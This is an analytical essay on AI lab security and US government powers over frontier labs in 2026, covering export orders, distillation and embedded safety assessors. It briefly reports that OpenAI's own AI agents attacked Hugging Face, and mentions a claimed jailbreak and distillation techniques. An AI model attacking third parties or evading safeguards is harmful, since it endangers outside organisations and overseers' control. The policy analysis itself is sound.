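Vetting by role means asking everyone in a given job the same questions about debts, outside work, travel and attempts to pressure them, and repeating the questions every year or so. It doesn't catch a careful liar. Ding hid his second job from Google, so the lab would have to compare answers with its own records, such as a badge used in California while its owner was logged in from Beijing. This checking intrudes on everyone it covers, which is a good reason to keep the number of sensitive jobs small.

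The support a lab offers has to make reporting a threat better for the employee than staying silent. A lab could provide a contact outside the employee's management, a lawyer, and a transfer away from the weights with no loss of pay or rank. It can't protect an employee's parents in another country, and some people will reasonably decide that telling anyone is too dangerous. Two-person approval helps these employees too, because there is less to gain from threatening someone who can't copy the weights alone.

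An appeal is hard to arrange when the suspicion comes from secret intelligence. The employee should at least learn the general reason. A reviewer with security clearance should be able to see the evidence and overrule the decision, and should come from outside both the lab's security team and the agency that supplied the information. The lab also has to distinguish theft from whistleblowing. The US Code protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, so if an engineer takes a document to a regulator for that reason, the lab should not treat them as a thief like Ding.

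## When governments use exceptional powers over AI labs

A lab can choose to vet its staff by role instead of nationality, but a government can overrule it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The government cited national security, but the order did very little to protect the models' weights from theft.

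### From sharing a warning to running a lab

The table lists five kinds of state involvement in a lab, from the least intrusive to the most.

| What the state does | Example | Could protecting weights require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares intelligence | An agency warns a lab that a foreign service has broken into one of its suppliers | Yes, against any capable state |
| Tests by agreement | An agency tries out a model before release, or tries to steal its weights | Yes, if the testers try to steal the weights |
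| Provides classified facilities | A lab keeps its most dangerous model at a guarded government site | Perhaps, at SL5 |
| Restricts exports | A lab needs a licence to send weights abroad | Perhaps for the weights, but not for customers' access |
| Takes control | Officials run the lab or give its managers orders | Only briefly, if managers refuse to stop a theft in progress |

A lab can't run its own foreign intelligence service, so it needs warnings from a government to withstand capable states. These warnings take away little of the lab's freedom as long as it can decide what to do with them.

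Testing is more ambiguous, because officials can test what a model can do or whether a thief could steal it. American policy in 2026 concentrated on what models can do. Such tests help decide how much protection a model needs, but a lab could cooperate with all of them and still keep its weights on a badly configured server.

Classified facilities matter only for models that need SL5, and even then the SL5 Task Force thinks a private company might be able to build and run them. Export rules can stop a lab from carelessly sending its weights to a data centre abroad, but they won't stop a thief, who would ignore the licence requirement.

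A government that took over a lab would still need the same chips, approval rules and limits on outgoing data as the previous managers did. It could order the lab to spend more on security, but so could a regulator. A government can also gain control without an emergency. President Trump and other officials have favoured buying stakes in AI companies, after the US government took 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI.

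### A voluntary framework with a secret threshold

On 2 June, ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed a much milder executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a way for the government to see the AI models most capable of hacking before other people do. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

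Ordinary bargaining shaped some of this. A draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The executive order mentions theft once, when it states that American policy is to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". The instructions that follow deal with securing government computers, finding and fixing software flaws, and prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. None directs a lab to protect its weights. The order does call for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections when the government gets access to a model, which is sensible because everyone who gets early access is another possible route for a thief.

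The same section states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order invokes none.

### What the Commerce Department ordered

The June 12 order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" to export the two models to any country or make them available to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One allows the department to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows it to require a licence when there is an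 "unacceptable risk" that a product will end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Lutnick didn't explain how this might happen. An administration official gave a more specific account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or get around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national security systems.

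Anthropic understood the complaint to be about Fable. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because the government has not published its evidence.

None of these reasons concerns the theft of weights. A customer who jailbreaks a model misuses it on the lab's servers, where the lab can watch for abuse and close the account, whereas a thief has a copy and can permanently remove its safeguards. Lutnick's order dealt with customers and required no additional protection for the weights. It could have affected theft by keeping foreign employees away from them, but that restriction would have the same weaknesses as other rules based on nationality.

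Export law may give the government more power over weights than over customers. The rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's country, a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and that the Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access doesn't count. Someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights. An employee who can read the weights probably does receive a release.

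The department could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a customer with enough answers can copy a model's abilities. The essay doubts this, because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out the original source code from it. The Trump administration had also given up a clearer legal basis in May 2025, when it rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items.

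In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what evidence there was of a military intelligence risk, whether other models had the same abilities, what it would take to lift the restriction, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

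### A licence by another name

In late June, the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had restored both models by 1 July, 19 days after the order.

By then the government had influenced a second lab without sending it an order. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it was doing so at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. Chief executive Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July, the administration approved a broad release.

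Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step created one. Labs now know what happened to the company that refused a request. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, but the conservative Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

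The evidence for this is good but limited. According to an administration official, Anthropic's refusal to pause prompted the order, so a voluntary request did turn into a command. OpenAI's case is less clear, because a company might cooperate out of caution or for commercial reasons. Hurel points out that early cooperation with the government can help a lab win contracts.

The main objection to this system is that, unlike under a proper licensing law, a lab can't read the criteria, count on a decision by a certain date, or appeal to an independent body. The administration says it finished its framework on 1 August but has described the contents only in general terms. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the advocacy group Protect Democracy filed against four federal offices on 1 September to get the framework, its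 legal basis, and the names of the companies taking part. Six weeks later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

Secrecy also makes abuse hard to rule out. Conner imagines an administration that secretly lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election but denies it to the other party's. Nothing suggests this has happened. But Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court over being designated a "supply chain risk", which followed a dispute about using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate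 and that another administration might have done the same. If the action was legitimate, publishing the criteria would have been the easiest way to show it.

### Did the government securitize the labs?

Hurel's RUSI commentary describes a "quiet relocation" of the question of who may use these models, from open politics to a small circle concerned with national security. She expects that other countries will turn to their own models or to Chinese ones, and that each lab will have to negotiate alone with a government that can hurt it. She doesn't object to governments seeing models early. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access and run its own tests, but its powers are public, in Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, while the American threshold is secret.

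The case only partly meets the Copenhagen School's standard for securitization. Lutnick presented a foreign military threat and took a measure that nobody had used on an AI model before. But he didn't have to persuade an audience, since he wrote confidentially to one company, which obeyed because it faced penalties. He also cited existing law, even if he stretched it. When the matter became public, members of Congress asked for reasons and the company Legion Legaltech sued, which suggests that they hadn't accepted the claim of an emergency.

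The Paris School's approach fits better. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, an established administrative tool for telling a company confidentially that it needs a licence for something. Officials normally use these letters to keep a particular product from a particular kind of buyer. Lutnick used this routine form to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people, and he did not need to make a speech about national survival to do it.

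### Copying a model by asking it questions

The government was more open about distillation. In April, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale, and said it would share information with American companies. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*.

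In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The firms allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and hid their location by using grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations".

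Distillation is also a normal technique. Helen Toner told a Senate committee in April that it is "not inherently nefarious" (Toner (2026)). Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from its larger ones, and academics distil commercial models for research. The agencies object to firms that break the American companies' terms of use to extract restricted abilities on a huge scale.

A lab can deal with a breach of its terms by checking who its customers are, limiting how much they can ask, and closing accounts. But limits on individual accounts aren't enough. If a lab allows each account 200 long answers a day, one account would need 50 days to collect the 10,000 transcripts that Anthropic counts as a successful attack. A firm with 500 accounts would need only 20 answers from each, so it could finish on the first morning, well within the limit. The lab therefore has to notice that the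 accounts belong together, for instance because they send similar questions or are paid for in the same way.

This is why the agencies want labs, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see. They also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and "subtly" altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make their copies worse. Altering answers is riskier than closing an account, because a researcher whose heavy use looks suspicious might get bad answers without finding out, and so couldn't complain.

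One could instead treat distillation as a hostile campaign by the Chinese state. In testimony to a House committee in April, Mahmood (2026) listed distillation among China's methods for "stealing and subverting" American AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions against Chinese firms whose distillation amounts to intellectual property theft, according to KEYT. Such sanctions usually require the president to declare a national emergency, but dozens of these declarations are already in force, the oldest from 1979.

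The public evidence supports the accusation of a breach much better than that of a state campaign. The agencies say that the firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but to show a state campaign they would need evidence that officials had ordered the work, funded it or used the results. The agencies also describe an obvious commercial motive, since distillation made the firms' models cheaper and faster to develop.

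The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used several American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and those two American models came out in August and September of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the whole accusation, but it is a reason for someone independent to check the evidence before a government acts on it.

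The agencies' recommendations don't depend on who is behind the copying. Account checks, for example, work just as well against an American start-up as against a foreign one. Sanctions need a named culprit, and they may deter firms that would otherwise only lose an account. But they can't replace account checks, because a firm that has lost access to American banks can still buy subscriptions through a reseller.

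### The measures compared

The five questions, this reference's checklist for telling ordinary security from securitization, separate these measures quite clearly.

| Measure | What is at stake | Enemy or capability | What it acts on | Ordinary, reviewable law | Can outsiders contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order and framework | Security of computer systems, American dominance | A capability, with a secret threshold | Release of new models | An executive order, with no statute for licensing | Hardly, while the framework is secret |
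| Order to Anthropic | National security | Military intelligence in named countries, but the ban covers all foreigners | Customers and employees | Export law, in a new and disputed use | Only afterwards, through Congress and lawsuits |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Not publicly explained | Not publicly explained | Customers | A request, so there is no decision to review | No |
| Account checks against distillation | A company's property | A pattern of use | The lab's own service | Contracts | Yes, unless the lab secretly alters answers |
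| Sanctions for distillation | American technological leadership | Named Chinese firms | Others | Sanctions law, based on a declared emergency | Partly, through petitions and courts |

The government's request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 shows a weakness of judging measures by their legal form. It was the gentlest of the government's interventions, since OpenAI could have refused. But it is also the hardest to challenge, because a court can review an order but not an informal request. Sharing intelligence does well on the checklist as long as the warnings are specific and a lab remains free to ignore them.

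### When an emergency would be justified

The Copenhagen School mostly warns against treating issues as emergencies. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Rita Floyd asks when doing so is morally right. Floyd adapts just war theory, which holds that a war can be justified only if it meets conditions for starting, fighting and ending it. The right-hand column of the table applies Floyd's main conditions to model weights.

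| What Floyd requires | What it would mean for weight theft |
|---|---|
| A real threat to the survival or essential character of something | Someone can probably get the weights soon, and could do catastrophic harm with them |
| The thing under threat deserves protection because it meets basic human needs | People's lives or a functioning society, and not just a company's lead |
| A sincere intention to protect it | Officials don't use the power to win a different dispute |
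| More expected good than harm | The danger outweighs the loss to customers, researchers and people who defend computers with the model |
| A better chance of success than the alternatives | The order closes the thief's route, and ordinary rules would not close it in time |
| Measures that fit the threat, do the least harm possible and respect human rights | Disconnecting certain servers, for example, instead of excluding every foreigner |
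| An end to the emergency once the threat is gone | The order states what would lift it |

Unlike the Copenhagen School, Floyd requires that the threat be real, though a sufficiently high probability is enough. A critic can object that nobody knows for certain whether a threat is real when they have to act. This is especially true of model theft, for which reliable probabilities don't exist. Even so, some evidence would clearly be a better basis for acting than a general fear of China.

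Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service controls an administrator's account at a lab. The account can reach the weights of a model that is much better at designing biological weapons than any model people can download. Two other agencies review the evidence and agree, but the lab's managers refuse to disconnect the servers because they would lose a few days' revenue. An order to disconnect them for 72 hours would meet most of Floyd's conditions, because the threat is specific, the harm would fall on the public, and the order would do little damage if the agency is wrong.

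The June order compares badly with this. The government showed the public no evidence that the threat was serious. It worried about military intelligence services in a few countries but excluded everyone who wasn't American or a lawful resident, including employees and the security staff of allied companies. The restriction ended after 19 days, which counts in its favour, but nobody outside the administration knew what would end it. The administration's long quarrel with Anthropic makes its intentions hard to judge, though it doesn't prove bad faith.

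### The best case for emergency powers

The government can still make a strong argument for having such powers. A thief with a fast connection could copy a large model within a day, while Congress needs months to pass a law. The best evidence of a theft may come from a source inside a foreign intelligence service, who could be killed if the government explained its actions in public. No company can insure against the worst outcomes, because the damage could far exceed what the lab and its insurer could pay.

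Even the government's critics accept some government power to restrict models, and the disagreement is mostly about the conditions. Anthropic said in its statement on the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict models.

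The need to act quickly justifies issuing an emergency order before a debate, but not keeping it in place indefinitely. The order could expire after, say, 14 days unless officials show that the danger continues. An order that lasts "until further notice" instead leaves the company to show that the danger has passed. Even with a time limit, officials may get used to renewing the order, as they have with the US national emergency over Iran declared in 1979. Each renewal should therefore require new evidence, and an order that still seems necessary after a few months should become a rule that applies to every lab.

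Protecting sources justifies keeping evidence from the public, but not from judges. American law already combines speed, secrecy and review in foreign intelligence surveillance. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize wiretapping immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. That court usually hears only the government's side, which makes mistakes more likely. A lab should therefore have a lawyer with a security clearance who can see the evidence and argue against the order. Export law provides much less court review, because Congress has exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the general statute on court review of agencies. Companies therefore have fewer grounds to challenge those decisions.

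Reporting to the legislature would help reveal problems a court can't see, such as a pattern of orders against one company or informal requests like the one to OpenAI. The four members who wrote to Lutnick suggested a classified discussion if he couldn't answer openly. A law could require such a briefing within days of any order or request, followed by a public account of the legal basis and the number of labs involved. Conner also wants Congress to be able to override a restriction. An override may come too late to help a company in the first week, but the possibility of one would give officials a reason to use the power carefully.

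The argument about uninsurable harm also applies to governments. When officials wrongly shut down a model, the company and its customers bear the losses, just as other people bear the harm when a lab underspends on security. A law could require the government to compensate a lab when a court finds that an emergency order had no reasonable basis. Officials could still act quickly, but they would have a reason to check the evidence first.

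## What desecuritization would look like in practice

An emergency order can expire on a fixed date, but the sense of emergency may last longer. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (Hansen, 2012) argues that nobody can desecuritize an issue by declaring that it is no longer a threat. The declaration still treats the issue as a security question, so no single statement ends an emergency in the way that saying "I promise" makes a promise. If a president announced on television that foreign spies no longer threaten the country's AI labs, viewers who hadn't thought about spies for months would think about them again, and the president would have once more claimed the authority to decide what counts as a threat.

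Issues leave the security category more gradually, as people start to argue about them in other terms, such as cost, fairness or working conditions. Hansen adds that relations with an opponent change during this process, so people don't first agree that the opponent is harmless and then stop talking about security. Hansen's point applies poorly to labs, since foreign intelligence services will keep trying to steal models however calmly anyone discusses them. But a country can still change who decides how to protect the labs, and who may object.

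### Four ways out

Hansen sorted the case studies that other scholars had written and found four forms of desecuritization, which can occur in combination.

Change through stabilisation is modelled on détente. In the late 1980s, Wæver thought that the East-West conflict could be managed but not solved, and that each side would tolerate more change if the other recognised its position. In a similar arrangement over labs, the United States and China would go on competing and spying, but they would treat a stolen model like other espionage, with prosecutions, expulsions and protests, and leave each other's data centres alone. This is probably the most realistic form of desecuritization between rival states. Hansen worries that it favours whoever already holds power, since détente meant respecting the security interests of repressive governments. A bargain over labs could likewise leave the security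 agencies in both countries with every power they had acquired.

In replacement, a new threat takes the place of an old one. Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran, for example, became less of a security matter while northern Iraq became more of one. Some theorists, following the German jurist Carl Schmitt, think this always happens because a political community needs an enemy. For labs, the obvious substitute for China is AI itself. A campaigner could say that the models are the real danger, then ask for the same secrecy and emergency orders as before. Hansen thinks some replacements are better than others. Wæver argued that Europe had made an enemy of its own violent past, which helped to keep its states from treating one another as threats. Fear of an uncontrolled model might also bring rival governments together, but a government can use that fear to justify suspending people's rights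 as easily as it can use fear of a foreign power.

In rearticulation, people settle the grievance that made the issue dangerous. Denmark and Germany went to war over their border in the nineteenth century, but after a referendum in 1920 and decades of policies for the minorities on each side, it is now hardly a political issue. A country could rearticulate weight theft as a harm that labs risk imposing on other people, and let those people help decide how much protection to require. Hansen warns that no such settlement is final, and that it may not have addressed the original grievance, as when a law satisfies the labs but leaves hospitals exposed to stolen models.

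Silencing removes an issue from security talk without bringing it into public debate. Hansen's example is Megan MacKenzie's study of Sierra Leone, where aid organisations described women who had fought in the civil war as victims and camp followers. Male ex-fighters, whom officials still considered dangerous, got money to help them return to civilian life, and the women lost out. Leaving lab security entirely to engineers risks a similar result, because an employee flagged by monitoring software for phoning relatives abroad would have nowhere to complain.

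Hansen allows that a "strategic time-out" from public debate might help when an issue is so charged that any discussion would turn it back into an emergency. But in Yugoslavia, decades of silence about Second World War massacres helped politicians revive old enmities in the late 1980s.

### How encryption stopped being a munition

In the early 1990s, American law classified strong encryption software as a munition, along with tanks and missiles. The State Department licensed exports on the advice of the NSA, which wanted to keep reading foreign communications. In practice, companies could easily export only products with short keys. A key is the number that unlocks a message. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that in August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one in eight days with about 120 computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit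 keys that Americans could use at home were much too long to find this way.

Software companies wanted the rules changed because they were losing foreign customers and had to make a weak version of each product for export. Cryptographers and civil liberties groups objected that officials were censoring research. Daniel Bernstein sued in 1995 because the State Department had told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley. A majority of the House of Representatives eventually sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The FBI and the NSA resisted because strong encryption would also help criminals and foreign armies.

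In 1996, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that wider use of encryption would benefit the country on balance. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had clearance to see the secret evidence, and they reported that the public could debate the policy sensibly without that evidence.

The government gave way in stages.

| Rules of | What changed | What the government kept |
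|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | Commercial encryption moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with civilian and military uses | Licences for most strong products, with easier exports of 56-bit products for companies that promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products needed only a one-time review, and banks and some other industries could get stronger ones | Licences for most other strong products |
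| January 2000 | Products of any key length could go to private customers in most countries after a one-time review, and published source code after a notice to the government | Bans on exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea, licences for many sales to foreign governments, and reports on some exports |

After the first stage, commercial encryption was legally no longer a weapon, but officials still made the important decisions in private. President Clinton issued his order under emergency powers because Congress had let the ordinary export statute lapse in 1994. He also declared that neither the public nor the courts could examine whether foreign companies already sold comparable products, because the facts were secret. The second stage came late, six months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found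 a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

It is hard to say which pressure mattered most. A federal judge ruled for Bernstein twice, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules violated free speech. Four months later, the White House announced the policy that became the rules of 2000. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case but never issued a final ruling. By that time Congress was also threatening to pass its own law, and foreign companies were selling strong encryption anyway.

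The outcome fits rearticulation best, because Americans had come to see encryption as something shoppers and banks needed, and the new rules met most of the companies' complaints. It also partly fits change through stabilisation, because the security agencies kept their reviews and never dropped their objection. Along with the new policy, the White House proposed spending $80 million to help the FBI deal with encrypted evidence.

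The encryption case is a poor guide to how much protection weights need. Encryption controls stopped companies from sharing technology they wanted to sell, and relaxing them made most computer users safer. Weight security protects labs from theft, and relaxing it would make those users less safe. The encryption controls were also failing because anyone could learn the mathematics from a book, while a set of weights that exists in only three guarded places can stay secret. The politics were different too, since business and civil liberties groups both wanted fewer restrictions in the 1990s. A law on lab security would cost the labs money, and most of the people it protected would not know they had benefited.

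The encryption case is more useful on procedure. Opponents could sue, publish, lobby and propose a bill, even though the government said that national security was at stake and that some of its evidence was secret.

### One lock, three rules

Weight security can return to normal politics without anyone removing a lock. Take the two-person rule again, this time for weights leaving a secure enclave. A government could impose it by emergency order:

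*To deny hostile powers the means to destroy this nation, no laboratory shall release model weights from a secure enclave without the approval of two persons acceptable to the Secretary. This order takes effect at once and remains in force until further notice. Recipients shall not disclose it.*

A regulator could write it as a precaution:

*A developer must ensure that the weights of any model above the capability threshold leave a secure enclave only when two authorized employees approve the transfer. The regulator will review the threshold every year.*

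Or labs, security experts, employees and the public could negotiate a standard:

*Two people who do not supervise each other approve every transfer of weights out of a secure enclave. A lab may use another method if an independent tester finds it at least as strong. Employees may appeal if a lab removes them from the list of approvers.*

| | Emergency order | Risk regulation | Negotiated standard |
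|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any lab and any weights that officials choose | Models above a published threshold | Labs that adopt the standard, or that a law or contract binds to it |
| Secrecy | The order itself is secret | The rule is public, and the lab's security plan is confidential | The text, drafts and objections are public, and each lab's setup is confidential |
| Review | Little, since few people know of the order | Inspectors, then a court | Independent testers, an appeal panel, and public comment on revisions |
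| Expiry | None | None for the duty, but a yearly review of the threshold | A vote every three years to keep, change or drop the rule |

The approval software could be identical in all three cases, and a thief who had bribed one employee would fail in each. The cases would differ in how changes are made. Suppose one of the approvers is a Chinese citizen who has worked at the lab for eight years without a complaint. Under the emergency order, an official could have her removed with a phone call, without giving a reason. The regulation as drafted leaves the choice of approvers to the lab, so her protection would depend on employment law. Under the standard, she could appeal her removal.

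The standard also has weaknesses. Nobody has to follow it until a law or a contract requires it, and the labs can afford to send more engineers than anyone else to the meetings where it is written. They might, for example, negotiate an exemption for training runs across several data centres, and the standard would then no longer require the same protection. The best arrangement is probably a law that imposes the duty and a public standard that supplies the details.

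The three versions correspond to the grammars of threat, risk and normal politics that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for in American texts about AI. Only two of their 25 texts used neither threat nor risk, so a rule like the third version would be unusual. They conclude that managing risks leads to more sustainable and cooperative policies than identifying threats does. That is plausible, but they studied how people wrote about AI and did not examine what the policies achieved.

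### What outsiders may see

Secrecy is the hardest practical problem. Securitization brings a right to withhold information, as Hansen points out, so the public may never demand a change it would have wanted had it known more. Labs need some secrets, but if a lab alone decides what to keep secret, it can also hide what is merely embarrassing.

In autumn 2026, the two leading labs began giving outsiders inside access, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had started work. The company said it couldn't publish everything itself because some of the information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*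 (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This arrangement improves on an earlier METR review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which relied solely on the company's own account and which Anthropic could have vetoed.

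Redactions can still remove much of the evidence from a published assessment. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to give it the full text. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, said that the missing information could accelerate other AI developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A few legislators could perhaps read the full text in confidence, as two American states did with the nuclear regulator's restricted drafts.

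OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have published their terms in some detail. Apollo did so in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in a thread that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

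| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What OpenAI can keep out of the report | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |
| What staff say in conversation | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | The published terms set no rule |
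| What the assessor can say about the limits | How redactions and refusals affected its conclusions | What access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

The board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, which sits above the company's managers, will receive Transluce's full findings, including what the public can't see. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper.

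*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites researchers at Nightingale who said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the agreed scope, but they know about the dispute only because Apollo was free to talk about it.

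None of these assessments tests whether a thief could take the weights. The arrangement might suit that job better. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI safety is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Methods for testing lab security are further along. An assessor could pick 50 weight transfers from the log, check that two people approved each one, and then hire someone to attempt a transfer with only one approval.

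The assessors also need independence. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, and that METR's staff have social ties to the labs and share a research centre with some lab employees. METR discloses those ties, to its credit, but disclosure doesn't remove them. Anthropic's power to revoke METR's authority is the more serious problem, and a law could fix it by giving assessors a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

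Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models, and had later probed its systems and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Assessors who test a lab's defences would need to work on the lab's own machines and take no copies away.

### When an employee speaks up

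Employees often know where to look for problems when an assessor may not. On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI said that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it hadn't fired them for raising concerns. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the three had helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's own AI agents on the company Hugging Face.

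The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A lab has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, but the three researchers would have good reason to protest if they are innocent. The problem is that the company investigated the case, judged it and announced the result by itself. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concludes more broadly that labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

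The law would probably not protect an employee who talks to an outside safety group, since the whistleblower exception in federal trade-secret law covers reports to officials or lawyers. California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, and it requires an anonymous internal channel. An embedded assessor would be a natural addition to the people who can receive protected reports, since the assessor already works in the building and has agreed to keep secrets.

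Under OpenAI's terms, if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation, NPR reports. This protects the company from careless leaks, but an engineer who thinks a manager is hiding a break-in won't use a channel that alerts management. Assessors should be able to hear such a complaint in private and take it to a regulator without revealing who made it. The employee would still have no right to hand over the weights or describe an unfixed security hole online.

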